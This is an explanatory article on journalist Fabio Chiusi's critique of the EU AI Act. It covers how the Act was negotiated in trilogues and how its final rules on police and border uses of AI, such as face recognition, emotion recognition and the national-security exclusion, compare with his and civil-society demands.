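# Fabio Chiusi's critique of how the EU AI Act was negotiated

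## Who is Fabio Chiusi, and how was the AI Act negotiated?

Fabio Chiusi is an Italian journalist and researcher who writes about automated decision-making, surveillance and border technology, in recent years mostly for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 after three years of bargaining between the EU's institutions, some of it behind closed doors. How much weight Chiusi's criticism of that bargaining deserves depends partly on what he could see of it and partly on how the EU makes laws.

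### Chiusi's work

Chiusi spent a decade reporting on technology, according to his 2024 speaker biography from re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. He then worked as a consultant and researcher on data and politics for the NGO Tactical Tech, and on AI in journalism for Polis, a media think-tank at the London School of Economics. He holds a master's degree in the philosophy of science from the same university, and from 2014 to 2025 he was an associate of the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, a research centre in Turin.

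He also worked in Italy's Chamber of Deputies during the 2018–2022 parliament. According to *Fabio Chiusi*, his lecturer profile at the University of San Marino, he was responsible for digital policy in the office of a Quaestor, one of the deputies who run the chamber's administration. Neither biography mentions any role in the AI Act negotiations, which he followed as an outsider.

Chiusi has led three projects at AlgorithmWatch. The first, *Automating Society Report 2020*, matters most for the AI Act because it came out on 28 October 2020, just under six months before the Commission's proposal. His complaints about EU policy in the report therefore cannot be a reaction to the Act's text. AlgorithmWatch published the report with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and a network of researchers gathered more than 100 cases of automated decision-making (ADM) in 16 European countries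 for it. Chiusi managed the project, co-edited the volume and, according to AlgorithmWatch's list of contributors, wrote the introduction, the chapter on the EU and the material on Italy and the United Kingdom.

The second project, Tracing the Tracers, examined the automated systems that governments adopted against COVID-19, such as contact-tracing apps and digital certificates. In the executive summary of the final report, *Tracing The Tracers 2021 report*, Chiusi (2021) found insufficient evidence that these tools had been central or even necessary to the response. His later language on borders is much harsher, but here he allowed that some uses, for example in vaccine research or early diagnosis, might have saved lives, and he warned against a "blunt, ideologically-based assessment" of the whole field.

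Automation on the Move, the third project, examined technology that the EU tests and uses on "people on the move", Chiusi and AlgorithmWatch's term for migrants, refugees and other travellers subject to border control. *Automation on the Move* lists some thirty EU-funded research projects. One is ROBORDER, which received about €8.9 million, 90% of it from the EU, to develop a border surveillance system of unmanned vehicles for air, land and water. Another is iBorderCtrl, a €4.5 million attempt to use emotion recognition in border checks. AlgorithmWatch also tried to make the workings of such projects public but, by its own account, failed.

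The project combined research and advocacy. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, another German foundation, funded it, and the project's stated goals included policy recommendations and "ideological critiques" of current practice. Through the project, AlgorithmWatch joined ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition that campaigns on surveillance technology in migration. Chiusi is therefore a well-informed critic but not a neutral one, though he does not necessarily share the coalition's demands.

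In Italian, Chiusi has written for *la Repubblica*, *L'Espresso*, *Wired* and the collective blog Valigia Blu, and has published several books, including a 2023 critique of Elon Musk's ideology. His work in English appears mainly through AlgorithmWatch, so people who don't read Italian see more of his research than his columns.

He also often appears with other people, which makes it easy to credit him with their words. For example, Lea's *AI at Europe's Borders*, a 2024 interview on the German news site netzpolitik.org, features both Chiusi and Antonella Napolitano, an independent researcher formerly at Privacy International. Napolitano gave the answers about what the AI Act permits at borders.

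In his answers there, Chiusi called artificial intelligence a "fundamentally vague" notion and treated it as one component of an automated decision-making (ADM) system. In his view, such a system includes not only technology but also "social, cultural aspects, and a lot of politics". A system for scoring benefit claimants, for example, would include the algorithm, the office that bought it and the policy it serves.

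### What the Act regulates

The AI Act uses a narrower definition. eucrim's *AI Act*, a summary of the deal in a journal of European criminal law, reports that the negotiators settled on a definition that follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A benefits office that ranks claimants with a fixed points formula, written entirely by its own staff, would be running an ADM system in Chiusi's sense but would probably fall outside the Act.

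The Act sets rules by risk for the systems it covers. The Commission presented this as a scale of four levels, and Baccini (2023) gave everyday examples of each in *22 hours not enough*, written for the Brussels news site Eunews.

The lowest level is minimal risk, which includes spam filters, and the Act imposes no further requirements on them. Limited risk covers systems such as chatbots, where the main duty is transparency, meaning that people should know they are dealing with a machine.

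Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The Act allows this software, but its supplier must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that a human can oversee it. Employers who use the software also have duties.

The highest category is unacceptable risk. Article 5 of the Act lists the practices it prohibits, and officials most often mention government "social scoring", which means rating citizens by their behaviour or personal traits. A company that breaks one of these bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for most other breaches is €15 million or 3%.

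The risk level depends mostly on how AI is used, and much less on the technology. For example, the negotiators banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but not everywhere. Much of the fight over the Act was therefore about which uses belonged on the list in Article 5, and with what exceptions. General-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, fall outside the four levels and have their own rules. The Act does not apply at all to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

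### How an EU law is made

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law like the AI Act. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate and vote, then amend the proposal. Both must approve the same text for it to become law.

EU laws can go through up to three readings and a formal conciliation procedure, but few do. Parliament and Council settled 89% of laws at first reading in the 2014–2019 term and 86% in the next, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). They do this through trilogues, closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on the final text before the formal votes.

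Before a typical trilogue, Parliament and the Council each settle their own position. Parliament then sends a team led by the rapporteur, the member in charge of the file, with "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups that want to take part. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei from Italy and Dragoş Tudorache from Romania. The country that holds the Council's rotating six-month presidency negotiates for all the governments. The negotiators work from a four-column table showing the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version, the Council's version and the compromise as it takes shape. Whatever they agree is informal, and according to the Council of the EU's guide to the process, *ordinary legislative procedure*, each institution must still formally approve it.

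Outsiders lose track of the law at the fourth column. The three starting positions and the result are public, but the trades in between are disclosed too late to matter or not at all. Access Info Europe (2015), a Madrid group that campaigns for access to official information, complained of a "severe lack of access" to basic facts such as who took part, what was on the agenda and which documents were used. It argued that this breached the EU treaties, which oblige the institutions to work as openly as possible and to meet in public when they consider and vote on draft laws.

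The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry that year. In July 2016, according to WiredGov's *Ombudsman calls for more trilogues transparency* (2016), she asked the institutions to publish trilogue dates, summary agendas, both sides' positions and the names of the decision-makers present. Two years later the EU's General Court ruled, in *De Capitani v Parliament*, that Parliament could not treat the fourth column as confidential by default when a citizen asked for it, which helps people who know what to ask for and can wait for a reply.

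There are arguments for negotiating this way. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, an explainer from Parliament's own research service, traces the practice to complaints that EU lawmaking was slow and prone to gridlock. Parliament has since tightened the rules for its negotiating team, which in the early days did not have to include the shadow rapporteurs or report back to the committee. Negotiators also find it easier to make concessions in private.

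But a trilogue deal usually reaches the full Parliament as a package, and members who dislike one article know that an amendment could reopen everything else. Anyone reconstructing the talks afterwards can compare the opening positions with the final text to see fairly reliably who gave way on a point, but the comparison does not show why they gave way or who had been pressing them.

### From proposal to law

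The AI Act went through all of these stages.

| Date | Step | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal | Parliament and Council start work on their positions |
| December 2022 | Council agrees its position | Governments have a negotiating mandate |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament votes on its position | 499 for, 28 against, 93 abstentions |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | Provisional agreement after some 36 hours of talks |
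| 2 February 2024 | Member-state ambassadors approve the text | The deal holds on the Council's side |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament's final vote | 523 for, 46 against, 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | Council's formal adoption | The text becomes law |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | Transition periods begin |

For the first two years the dispute was fairly easy to follow because it ran through published drafts and committee votes. That changed in a single day, 14 June 2023. The European Parliament's verbatim record of that day's sitting, *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), shows Tudorache asking colleagues for "a powerful mandate" before the vote. After the vote, Tudorache asked for the file to go to negotiations with the other institutions and added, "In fact, we start tonight."

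The trilogues lasted until December. The session planned as the last began at about 3:30 p.m. on 6 December, with Spain negotiating for the Council. Just beforehand, Benifei told a Eunews event that the core of the law was already agreed, but that Parliament and Council still had "significant disagreements", including over safety checks on the most powerful models and over surveillance. On surveillance, he was open to some of the governments' requests but wanted independent supervision, "so that the state does not control itself".

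Twenty-two hours later the negotiators stopped without a deal. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, announced on X that they would resume at nine the next morning. Baccini's report from that afternoon gives a fair idea of how much an outsider could learn while the outcome was still open. Baccini wrote that the negotiators had "reportedly" agreed in principle on foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models, but were stuck on what police forces should be barred from doing. Parliament's team was under pressure to accept almost all of the Council's position on policing, according to the report, which named no source for any of this. The later texts can confirm where the two sides ended up, but not whether Parliament's team was under pressure.

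The talks resumed on 8 December and ended in agreement late that night. The institutions announced a political deal on 9 December, but officials still had to finish the wording at technical level, and lawyer-linguists then had to revise it. For some weeks, people praised and attacked a law whose final text they could not read, so comments from that period need checking against the later wording.

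The formal votes were not close. Support in Parliament grew slightly between June 2023 and March 2024, and abstentions fell by nearly half, although votes against rose from 28 to 46. These totals are weak evidence of support for the contested articles, because in March members voted on the whole package. A member who disliked the police exceptions but wanted the rules on hiring software could not vote on them separately.

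The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules did not apply immediately. The December deal had set a two-year waiting period, with exceptions for specific provisions.

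## What did Chiusi want from EU rules, and how did the 2021 proposal compare?

Chiusi had put most of his demands in writing by the time the Commission published its proposal in April 2021. He wanted rules for automated decisions, however simple the software, and safeguards in place before authorities started using a system. He was also open to an outright ban on live face recognition in public spaces. The proposal met each of these demands only in part.

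### Why automated decisions and not "AI"

Chiusi takes his definition of an ADM system from the first edition of AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* report. In *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Chiusi (2020) explained that such a system has four parts: a model of how to reach a decision, an algorithm that turns the model into code, the data the code uses, and "the entire political and economic environment surrounding its use". The software can be much simpler than the deep learning behind most current AI.

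Chiusi gives the example of contact tracing. One government offers a voluntary Bluetooth app. Another combines Bluetooth with GPS, makes the app compulsory and punishes people who refuse to use it. The apps share much of the same technology, but Chiusi counts them as different automated decision-making (ADM) systems because the rules around them differ.

A law that followed this definition would have to cover the software, the office that uses it, and the office's reasons for using it. That is hard to legislate, because a regulator can test a product and fine its supplier but can't certify a political environment.

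Writing "ADM" into the law instead of "AI" would not settle which systems the law covers, either. *When is a decision automated* (Palmiotto, 2024) examines systems used in migration and asylum and argues that current legal definitions of ADM leave out software that assists officials without replacing them. Chiusi's definition includes such software, but a narrower legal one might not.

### The Automating Society Report 2020

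*Life in the automated society* (2020), Chiusi's introduction to the report, opens with a protest in London. School exams were cancelled that summer because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used a statistical model to award grades. Ofqual expected teachers to be too generous and wanted the spread of grades to resemble earlier years. The model relied heavily on each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a weak school could get too low a grade. Thousands of students got lower grades than they expected. They protested with signs such as "Grade my work, not my postcode", and the government went back to the teachers' predictions.

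Chiusi blamed the people who designed and deployed the model, saying that "the ghost within it is always human". He thought software could have made grades fairer and easier to compare, but that poor design and oversight had wasted the chance.

Much of his other evidence concerns secrecy. Poland's law on a system for detecting criminal bank accounts set a prison term of up to five years for disclosing the system's algorithms or risk indicators. Laws requiring openness did not help much. Spain regulates automated administrative decisions and has a freedom of information law, yet public bodies rarely shared details. France had a transparency law from 2016 but made exceptions, for example for Parcoursup, the system that sorts university applicants. He also cites Slovenia, where the police started using face recognition five years before the country legalised police use of it.

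Part of Chiusi's conclusion was that protection should come before pilots and deployments. Activists can usually respond only once a trial or deployment has begun, and by then the system may already have violated people's rights. In February 2020, for example, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, but only after the government had used it.

These cases are good evidence that secrecy and weak enforcement existed in many countries, but weaker evidence of how often automation does harm, because the researchers collected cases rather than drawing a sample. Chiusi wrote that the "vast majority" of uses tended to put people at risk, and he named only a few successes, such as a Portuguese system that had reportedly cut prescription fraud by 80% in a year. But he also wrote that a true judgement would need more data.

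The report's recommendations are unsigned, so they are the position of a project Chiusi managed and may not be his own words. They call for EU legislation requiring every member state to keep a public register of the automated decision-making systems its authorities use, listing each system's purpose, logic and developer. Researchers, journalists and civil society groups would get access to training data and results. Independent auditors would check the systems, though the authors admitted they did not yet have satisfying answers about who should audit what, or who should audit the auditors.

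The recommendations include an urgent EU ban, "until further notice", on public uses of face recognition that "might amount to mass surveillance". The same passage endorses risk-based regulation, on the grounds that ADM systems are not all equally dangerous. In his introduction, Chiusi went further, though more tentatively. He suggested that some activities, such as social welfare, might not be suitable for automation at all, and that live face recognition in public might deserve a complete ban.

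### The white paper and the missing moratorium

Chiusi wrote the report's EU chapter with Kristina Penner. Much of it deals with the white paper on AI that the Commission published on 19 February 2020. Ursula von der Leyen had promised to regulate AI within 100 days of becoming Commission president. Kayser-Bril pointed out in *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, written for AlgorithmWatch, that von der Leyen instead presented a discussion paper on day 80.

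The Commission suggested binding requirements for high-risk AI and voluntary quality labels for the rest. An application would count as high-risk if it carried significant risks in a sector where significant risks were expected. Penner and Chiusi reported criticism that this definition was circular and so vague that it could miss important systems, including VioGén, which Spain uses to assess the risk of domestic violence. They took their examples from AlgorithmWatch's own response to the Commission, so the chapter does not independently support the criticism. In the public consultation, 42.5% of respondents agreed with limiting compulsory requirements to high-risk AI, while 30.6% had doubts.

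The sharpest complaint was about face recognition. A leaked draft of the white paper included a moratorium of three to five years on its live use in public places. Just before publication, Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for digital policy, called for a "pause", but officials quickly added that this would not stop national governments from using the technology under existing rules. The final version contained no moratorium and called for a "broad European debate". Eunews' *Riconoscimento facciale più prudenza non perdere le nostre libertà* (2020) also described the published text as less strict than the Commission's earlier plan. In his introduction, Chiusi blamed the change on a "lack of political courage".

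In the Commission's defence, dropping the moratorium did not make face recognition legal. As the white paper noted, EU data protection law already prohibited using biometric data to identify people, except under specific conditions. But the Commission also described the technology as an exception in practice, and Penner and Chiusi could point to schools, stadiums and airports where the project's researchers had found it.

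They also thought the Commission had its priorities wrong. It described the risks of AI as "potential" and the benefits as real, and called on hospitals and public administrations to adopt the technology quickly. Penner and Chiusi doubted that the EU could both lead the AI market and protect people's rights.

### The April 2021 proposal

Fourteen months after the white paper, the Commission did propose a ban on some uses of remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance from bodily features such as the face. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Proposta di regolamento del Parlamento europeo e del Consiglio* (2021), the Italian version of the proposal, prohibited police from using it live in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent a terrorist attack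 or a specific, imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or to look for suspects in serious crimes.

The exception for suspects covered a wide range of offences. It applied to any offence on the European arrest warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. Vincenzo Tiani noted in slides for a conference talk that the list includes organised theft, fraud, counterfeiting and corruption. As safeguards, police needed prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority except in emergencies, and they had to limit each use in time and area. Each member state could also decide whether to allow such searches at all.

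The ban did not apply to searches of recorded footage, which the Commission classed as high-risk, or to private companies, which remained subject to data protection law. The 2020 recommendations covered any public use that might amount to mass surveillance, without distinguishing between live and recorded images or between police and companies.

The high-risk list covered eight areas:

- biometric identification
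- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The proposal also defined AI widely, including statistical methods and rule-based systems as well as machine learning. This was closer to Chiusi's idea of ADM than the narrower definition in the final Act. If the United Kingdom had still been in the EU, Ofqual's grading model would probably have counted as high-risk AI. But Ofqual could have assessed its own compliance, and the proposal gave students with a wrong grade no right to complain.

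Other demands from the 2020 report fared similarly.

| Demand in the 2020 report | Commission's proposal of April 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| Public registers of the ADM systems that authorities use | A public EU database of high-risk systems, in which suppliers register their products; authorities need not register their use |
| Independent audits | Suppliers assess most high-risk systems themselves |
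| Access to data for researchers, journalists and civil society | Access for public authorities only |
| Ban on face recognition that might amount to mass surveillance | Ban on live police use in public spaces, with three exceptions |

The database illustrates the difference between regulating products and regulating decisions. A citizen could have looked up whether a program for assessing benefit claims was on the market, but not whether the local benefits office used it.

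The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models either. It classified systems by their intended purpose, and a model that can write poems, code and job rejections has no single purpose. ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. The 2020 recommendations had not asked for such rules, so the Commission did not ignore them on this point.

### What Chiusi wrote in 2021

No direct comment by Chiusi on the April 2021 proposal has turned up in Valigia Blu or on AlgorithmWatch's site, though he may well have made one elsewhere. The closest is in the final Tracing the Tracers report, from December 2021, where he complained in the recommendations that "precise rules and limits to AI-based applications are still absent." That was accurate, since the proposal was not yet law, but it is not a judgment of the proposal. He also wrote, without naming the AI Act, that new legal frameworks "in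 Europe and beyond" were about to expand the governance of automated decision-making enormously.

Chiusi wanted a ban on biometric recognition in publicly accessible spaces where it "amounts to mass surveillance", even during a health emergency. He listed no exceptions for the police. His wording in 2020 had been more tentative.

However, Chiusi did not see regulation only as a way to restrict AI. In his chapter of the full report, *Automating COVID responses* (2021), by Appelman, van Brakel and colleagues, he surveyed medical uses of AI. He thought the more promising results could justify experiments, and he could imagine interesting future uses once the EU and others regulated the technology more strictly.

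### Risk or rights?

The European Commission wanted to promote AI while addressing the high risks it might pose to safety and fundamental rights. It considered options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system, and chose to put most of the burden on high-risk uses. It did not expect the Act to protect rights by itself. Two of the officials responsible for the policy, Sioli and Viola (2021, *European Commission*), presented the Act in an article for an Italian technology site as part of a larger set of European and global rules.

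Critics who wanted a rights-based law started from the person affected by an AI system. Ofqual's model, for example, kept the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years, so it worked by that measure, but this did not help a student who got the wrong grade. A rights-based law would entitle that student to an explanation and a remedy, and it would forbid uses that violate basic rights even if they were useful on average.

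Digital rights groups made this case in the Commission's consultation. Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) listed six objections, including the weakness of the prohibitions in Article 5 and the treatment of emotion recognition and "AI polygraph" systems. EDRi is a Brussels-based network of such groups, and its *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) built on its earlier calls for a rights-based law and a ban on biometric mass surveillance.

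In November 2021, 114 civil society organisations (2021) argued in a joint statement that AI worsens existing imbalances of power and that the harm often falls on the most marginalised people. Statewatch, one of the signatories, lists AlgorithmWatch among the drafters in its notice *EU* (2021), so the statement reflects AlgorithmWatch's position, but not necessarily Chiusi's.

The two camps' positions were closer than their labels suggest. The joint statement asked for a more flexible way of categorising risk rather than an end to risk categories. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, took a similar position two days after the proposal came out. Pingen reports in *EDPS Comments on Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* that he welcomed the risk-based approach but stressed the need for a ban on remote biometric identification in public.

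In June 2021, he and the board of national data protection authorities jointly called for such a ban. Fortune's *Ban facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces* (2021) quoted AlgorithmWatch as welcoming their opinion and agreeing that some uses of AI are inherently incompatible with fundamental rights.

In 2020 and 2021, AlgorithmWatch and its allies accepted that the law would sort AI by risk and fought over which uses it should ban. Toscano (2025) has since made a more radical argument in *Oltre il risk-based approach, verso un "costituzionalismo algoritmico sostanziale" nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*. He considers the Act's foundations, a purely functional definition of AI and a risk-based approach, structurally inadequate.

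## What does the Act let police, border and security agencies do?

Chiusi's clearest statement about the finished Act is one sentence on migration in *The Automated Fortress Europe*, an article from May 2024. He argues that the law could have been a "counter-weight" to the EU's demand for border technology, with transparency duties and even bans, but that the member states rejected most of these safeguards. Neither this article nor his later work on borders goes through the Act provision by provision. A comparison of the legal texts supports much of his complaint, although several of the final rules are stricter than those the Commission proposed in 2021.

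### Chiusi's case against automated borders

The article draws on the 31 projects in AlgorithmWatch's Automation on the Move database. Chiusi argued that these research projects treat migrants as a threat and that their results often end up in use. One of his examples is ANDROMEDA, a surveillance project that held a trial in the Evros river delta in Greece. Lena Karamanidou, an independent researcher, compared the trial equipment with later footage on Greek television and concluded that the local police had kept using it.

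He also described how hard it was to get information about the projects. The EU's Research Executive Agency, which manages the funding, released the grant agreement for a border surveillance project called NESTOR with 169 consecutive pages blacked out. The agency also refused at first to disclose how the ROBORDER team evaluated its system, but later relented.

In Lea's interview, Chiusi said that border AI "can — and will" amplify social and political bias. He said the border projects focused on saving guards time, money and mental effort, and that he struggled to see how they would save lives. He also repeated his point from his re:publica talk that the ethics checks on these projects are mostly shallow.

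*No Access to Border Tech*, an AlgorithmWatch policy brief from the same project, supports Chiusi's point about ethics checks. According to the brief, reviewers in two EU research programmes rejected only one border-security proposal on ethical grounds. They thought it might have military uses, yet other projects that named military bodies as possible users were funded. The brief names no author, so it counts as AlgorithmWatch's position rather than Chiusi's. It is more hopeful than he is about the AI Act, and describes the Act's implementation as an opportunity to set transparency standards for border AI.

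A year later, *Border Surveillance on the Move to Enforce Restrictive Measures* (Chiusi, 2025) examined two newer projects. BorderForce is developing transportable command stations that combine data from drones, satellites and social media, because fixed systems cover only 13% of the EU's external borders. SEAGUARD is planning something similar at sea. The agency blacked out almost all of SEAGUARD's grant agreement, including the headings and the list of critical risks. Its director argued that criminals could exploit the details, which is a weak reason to hide headings, though a fair one for detection methods.

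Chiusi concluded that both projects increase "automated discrimination". His evidence for the secrecy is strong, because he has the blacked-out documents. His claim about discrimination is still a prediction, because both projects run until 2027 and nobody can yet measure how their systems affect people.

### Where the Act does not apply

Article 2(3) of the adopted text excludes AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, whichever agency uses it. A police force that uses face recognition only to hunt foreign spies is exempt from the whole Act, including the bans in Article 5. If it uses the same software to look for burglars, the Act applies. The Commission's 2021 proposal had excluded only military AI.

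Border control is listed as a high-risk area under the Act and does not count as national security by default. A drone system for both navies and coast guards would therefore still fall under the Act when coast guards use it.

The Act also excludes AI built solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)) and research and testing before a product reaches the market (Article 2(8)). Most of the work in Chiusi's database would qualify. Tests in real-world conditions do not, but it can be hard to tell when a trial becomes a real-world test. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a 2025 report openly critical of AI in policing and border control, raises this question about the trials in Evros.

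The Act also limits its protection to affected people who are in the EU, which matters to migrants. For example, a woman in Lagos whose visa application fails after an AI risk assessment has no right under the Act to an explanation, although data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights may give her one. The Act also exempts foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI when cooperating with European police, provided they offer "adequate safeguards". Statewatch points out that the Act does not define these or name anyone to judge them.

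### Bans with exceptions

Article 5(1)(h) keeps the Commission's ban on live remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces. For example, police may not set up mobile cameras with face recognition in a shopping mall to look for wanted people, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. Parliament's 2023 text had no exceptions. The final Act restored the Commission's three exceptions, for victims and missing people, for imminent threats and for suspects, but changed their scope. Police can now search for any missing person, not only children, but they can search for crime victims only in cases of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation.

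The exception for suspects is narrower than in 2021. The final provision raises the sentence threshold from three years to four and replaces the European arrest warrant list with a list of 16 offences, which include murder, rape and armed robbery but not fraud or corruption.

As in the proposal, police need a national law to use real-time remote biometric identification and, except in emergencies, prior approval. The final Act adds that in an emergency they must request approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. Recital 35 rules out any decision against a person based solely on the system's output. Police must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before any use.

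Searches of recorded footage remain high-risk, but police now need approval within 48 hours, except for an initial attempt to identify a suspect from facts linked to a crime. The ban on live face recognition covers only law enforcement, so it does not stop border authorities from using it for border control.

The ban on crime prediction, in Article 5(1)(d), is narrow too. Police may not use AI to predict solely from a person's profile or personality traits that they will commit a crime. They may use it to support a human assessment of someone if objective facts already link that person to a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, such as which streets will have burglaries. It also does not cover migration, so an authority can still profile travellers to estimate whether they will overstay a visa. The ProtectNotSurveil coalition unsuccessfully asked for the ban to cover migration.

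A third ban stops anyone from using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. It has an unclear exception for police, which might cover only the labelling of lawfully collected images or all police use of biometric data to infer these traits. Statewatch thinks the Spanish version supports the broader reading. The European Data Protection Supervisor has warned against treating the exception as a general exemption.

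In the interview with Chiusi, Antonella Napolitano said that these gaps create a "two-tier system", in which authorities can use technologies on people coming to Europe that they cannot use on EU citizens. Her description fits the Act's effects better than its wording, which does not distinguish by citizenship. The ban on emotion recognition at work also protects migrants, and police may use emotion recognition on citizens. But the gap in the profiling ban mostly affects foreigners, because they are the ones who apply for visas and asylum.

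### Weaker duties for high-risk systems

Police and border systems that the Act does not ban are often classed as high-risk, which imposes duties on the supplier and the authority using the system. However, the final Act weakens several of these duties.

| Safeguard | General rule | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration (Article 49) | Suppliers and public authorities register high-risk systems in a public database | Police, migration and border systems go into a non-public section, with fewer details |
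| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public authorities assess the risks before first use and register a summary | Police and border authorities do the assessment but register no summary |
| Double-checking biometric matches (Article 14) | Two people must confirm a match | EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities |
| Check before use (Article 46) | The system must first pass a conformity assessment | Police can start in an emergency and ask for permission afterwards |
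| Notice (Article 50) | People must know when they face emotion recognition | Not required where the law permits the system for detecting or investigating crime |
| Consent to real-world tests (Article 60) | Test subjects must agree | Police can skip consent if asking would prevent the test |

The non-public register is the part of the Act most relevant to Chiusi's complaint about secrecy. The 2021 proposal would have let anyone look up a border system in the EU database, but Article 49(4) lets only the Commission and the supervisory authorities do so. There are good reasons to keep individual investigations secret, but as Statewatch argues, the public should be able to know what methods the police have.

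The impact assessment is a gain, since the Commission had not proposed one. An authority must describe how it will use the system, who might suffer harm and what it will do if that happens. It then notifies the supervisory authority of the results. It is uncertain how useful this will be. Statewatch cites an analysis of ten such assessments that found large differences in length and completeness.

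Suppliers can also take a listed system out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that makes scanned asylum files searchable might qualify, but software that profiles people never does. The supplier decides whether a system qualifies, but it must document its assessment and register the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* shortened the registration form, and suppliers no longer have to summarise their reasons there.

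The Act's final list of high-risk systems omits software that forecasts migration, which Parliament had wanted to include. One example is EuMigraTool, which the €4.9 million EU project ITFLOWS developed to predict monthly asylum applications. Chiusi reported that the project's own board of users, which included the Red Cross and Oxfam, had warned that governments could misuse the tool to close borders.

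Finally, the Act gives the EU's large migration and police databases extra time to comply. Under Article 111, their AI components have until 31 December 2030 if they go into use before 2 August 2027. The databases include the Visa Information System and ETIAS, the planned travel authorisation system for visa-free visitors. Both will use algorithms to estimate whether a traveller poses a security, migration or health risk.

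The bans in Article 5 still apply, so Statewatch exaggerates when it calls this a "total exemption" until 2030. The 2021 proposal would have exempted existing components of these databases indefinitely, unless a change in the underlying law significantly altered those components.

### A lie detector at the border

The iBorderCtrl project illustrates what Chiusi meant by lost safeguards. The EU funded it in full, and it ran from September 2016 to August 2019. Its system analysed travellers' "micro-expressions", facial movements that last a fraction of a second, to assess whether they were lying to a real or virtual border guard. The project ended long before the Act, but a similar product could appear at any time.

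The Commission's 2021 proposal would have allowed border authorities to use lie detectors and emotion recognition. It classed both as high-risk, so suppliers would have had to manage the risks and register their products publicly. Border authorities would not have had to assess the effect on travellers' rights.

Parliament's 2023 text would probably have banned AI lie detectors, because it prohibited AI that infers emotions in policing, border management, workplaces and education. Some doubt remains because Parliament also kept "polygraphs and similar tools" on the high-risk list where other laws permitted them. A supplier could have argued that its product detected lies rather than emotions.

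The final Act kept the ban on emotion recognition only for workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. An employer may not use it to check whether a worker is lying about being ill, but a border guard may use it on the same worker at the airport if other EU or national law allows it. The European Data Protection Supervisor criticised this difference. The Act protects workers and students because they have less power than their employer or school, and a traveller facing a border guard is in a similar position.

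The supplier could not use the filter to avoid the high-risk duties, because judging whether someone is truthful almost certainly counts as profiling. The border authority would have to carry out an impact assessment, which is more than the Commission had asked for. But the public could not look up the system, and the high-risk duties now start only in December 2027. Chiusi is right about this example, because a ban in the migration context was under discussion and the final Act does not contain it.

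### The negotiators' defence

Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who negotiated for the Council, said the deal kept an "extremely delicate balance" between promoting AI and respecting fundamental rights.

One argument is that the EU had little choice on national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and recital 24 of the Act relies on that article. The EU's Court of Justice has read such limits more narrowly. According to Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the court ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that the exception covers only purely governmental activity. If a state makes private companies take part, for example by ordering telephone companies to store data, EU rules can apply. The Act's exclusion covers private companies too, and the paper's abstract describes the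 exclusion as contrary to earlier case law.

The ruling is a good argument against the claim that the treaty forced negotiators to write such a broad exclusion, but a weaker one for overturning the exclusion, because legislators can choose to regulate less than the treaty allows. The rulings also concern communications data, and Prabu and Wisniak (2026) acknowledge in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that it is uncertain how far the rulings extend to AI.

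Courts can still check whether a government's national security claim is genuine. Spain, for example, cited national security when it refused to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. In 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court rejected that argument and ordered the government to give access to the code.

Defenders of the deal can also point out that live face recognition requires a judge's authorisation. This is a real restraint, although an independent administrative authority can take the judge's place. The Act requires no such approval for using a lie detector on a traveller.

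The third argument, that the Act created new bans, is correct. The ban on crime prediction was not even in the Commission's proposal. Before the Act, EU data protection law restricted police use of face recognition but did not specifically prohibit live searches in public. A government that wants to allow such searches must now pass a law within the Act's limits. Critics compare the Act with Parliament's position, which had more protections, and defenders compare it with the earlier law, which had fewer, so both are correct.

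### Pride marches in Hungary

The ban on live face recognition in Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. Hungary tested it within months by outlawing Pride events and allowing the police to use face recognition to identify people who took part.

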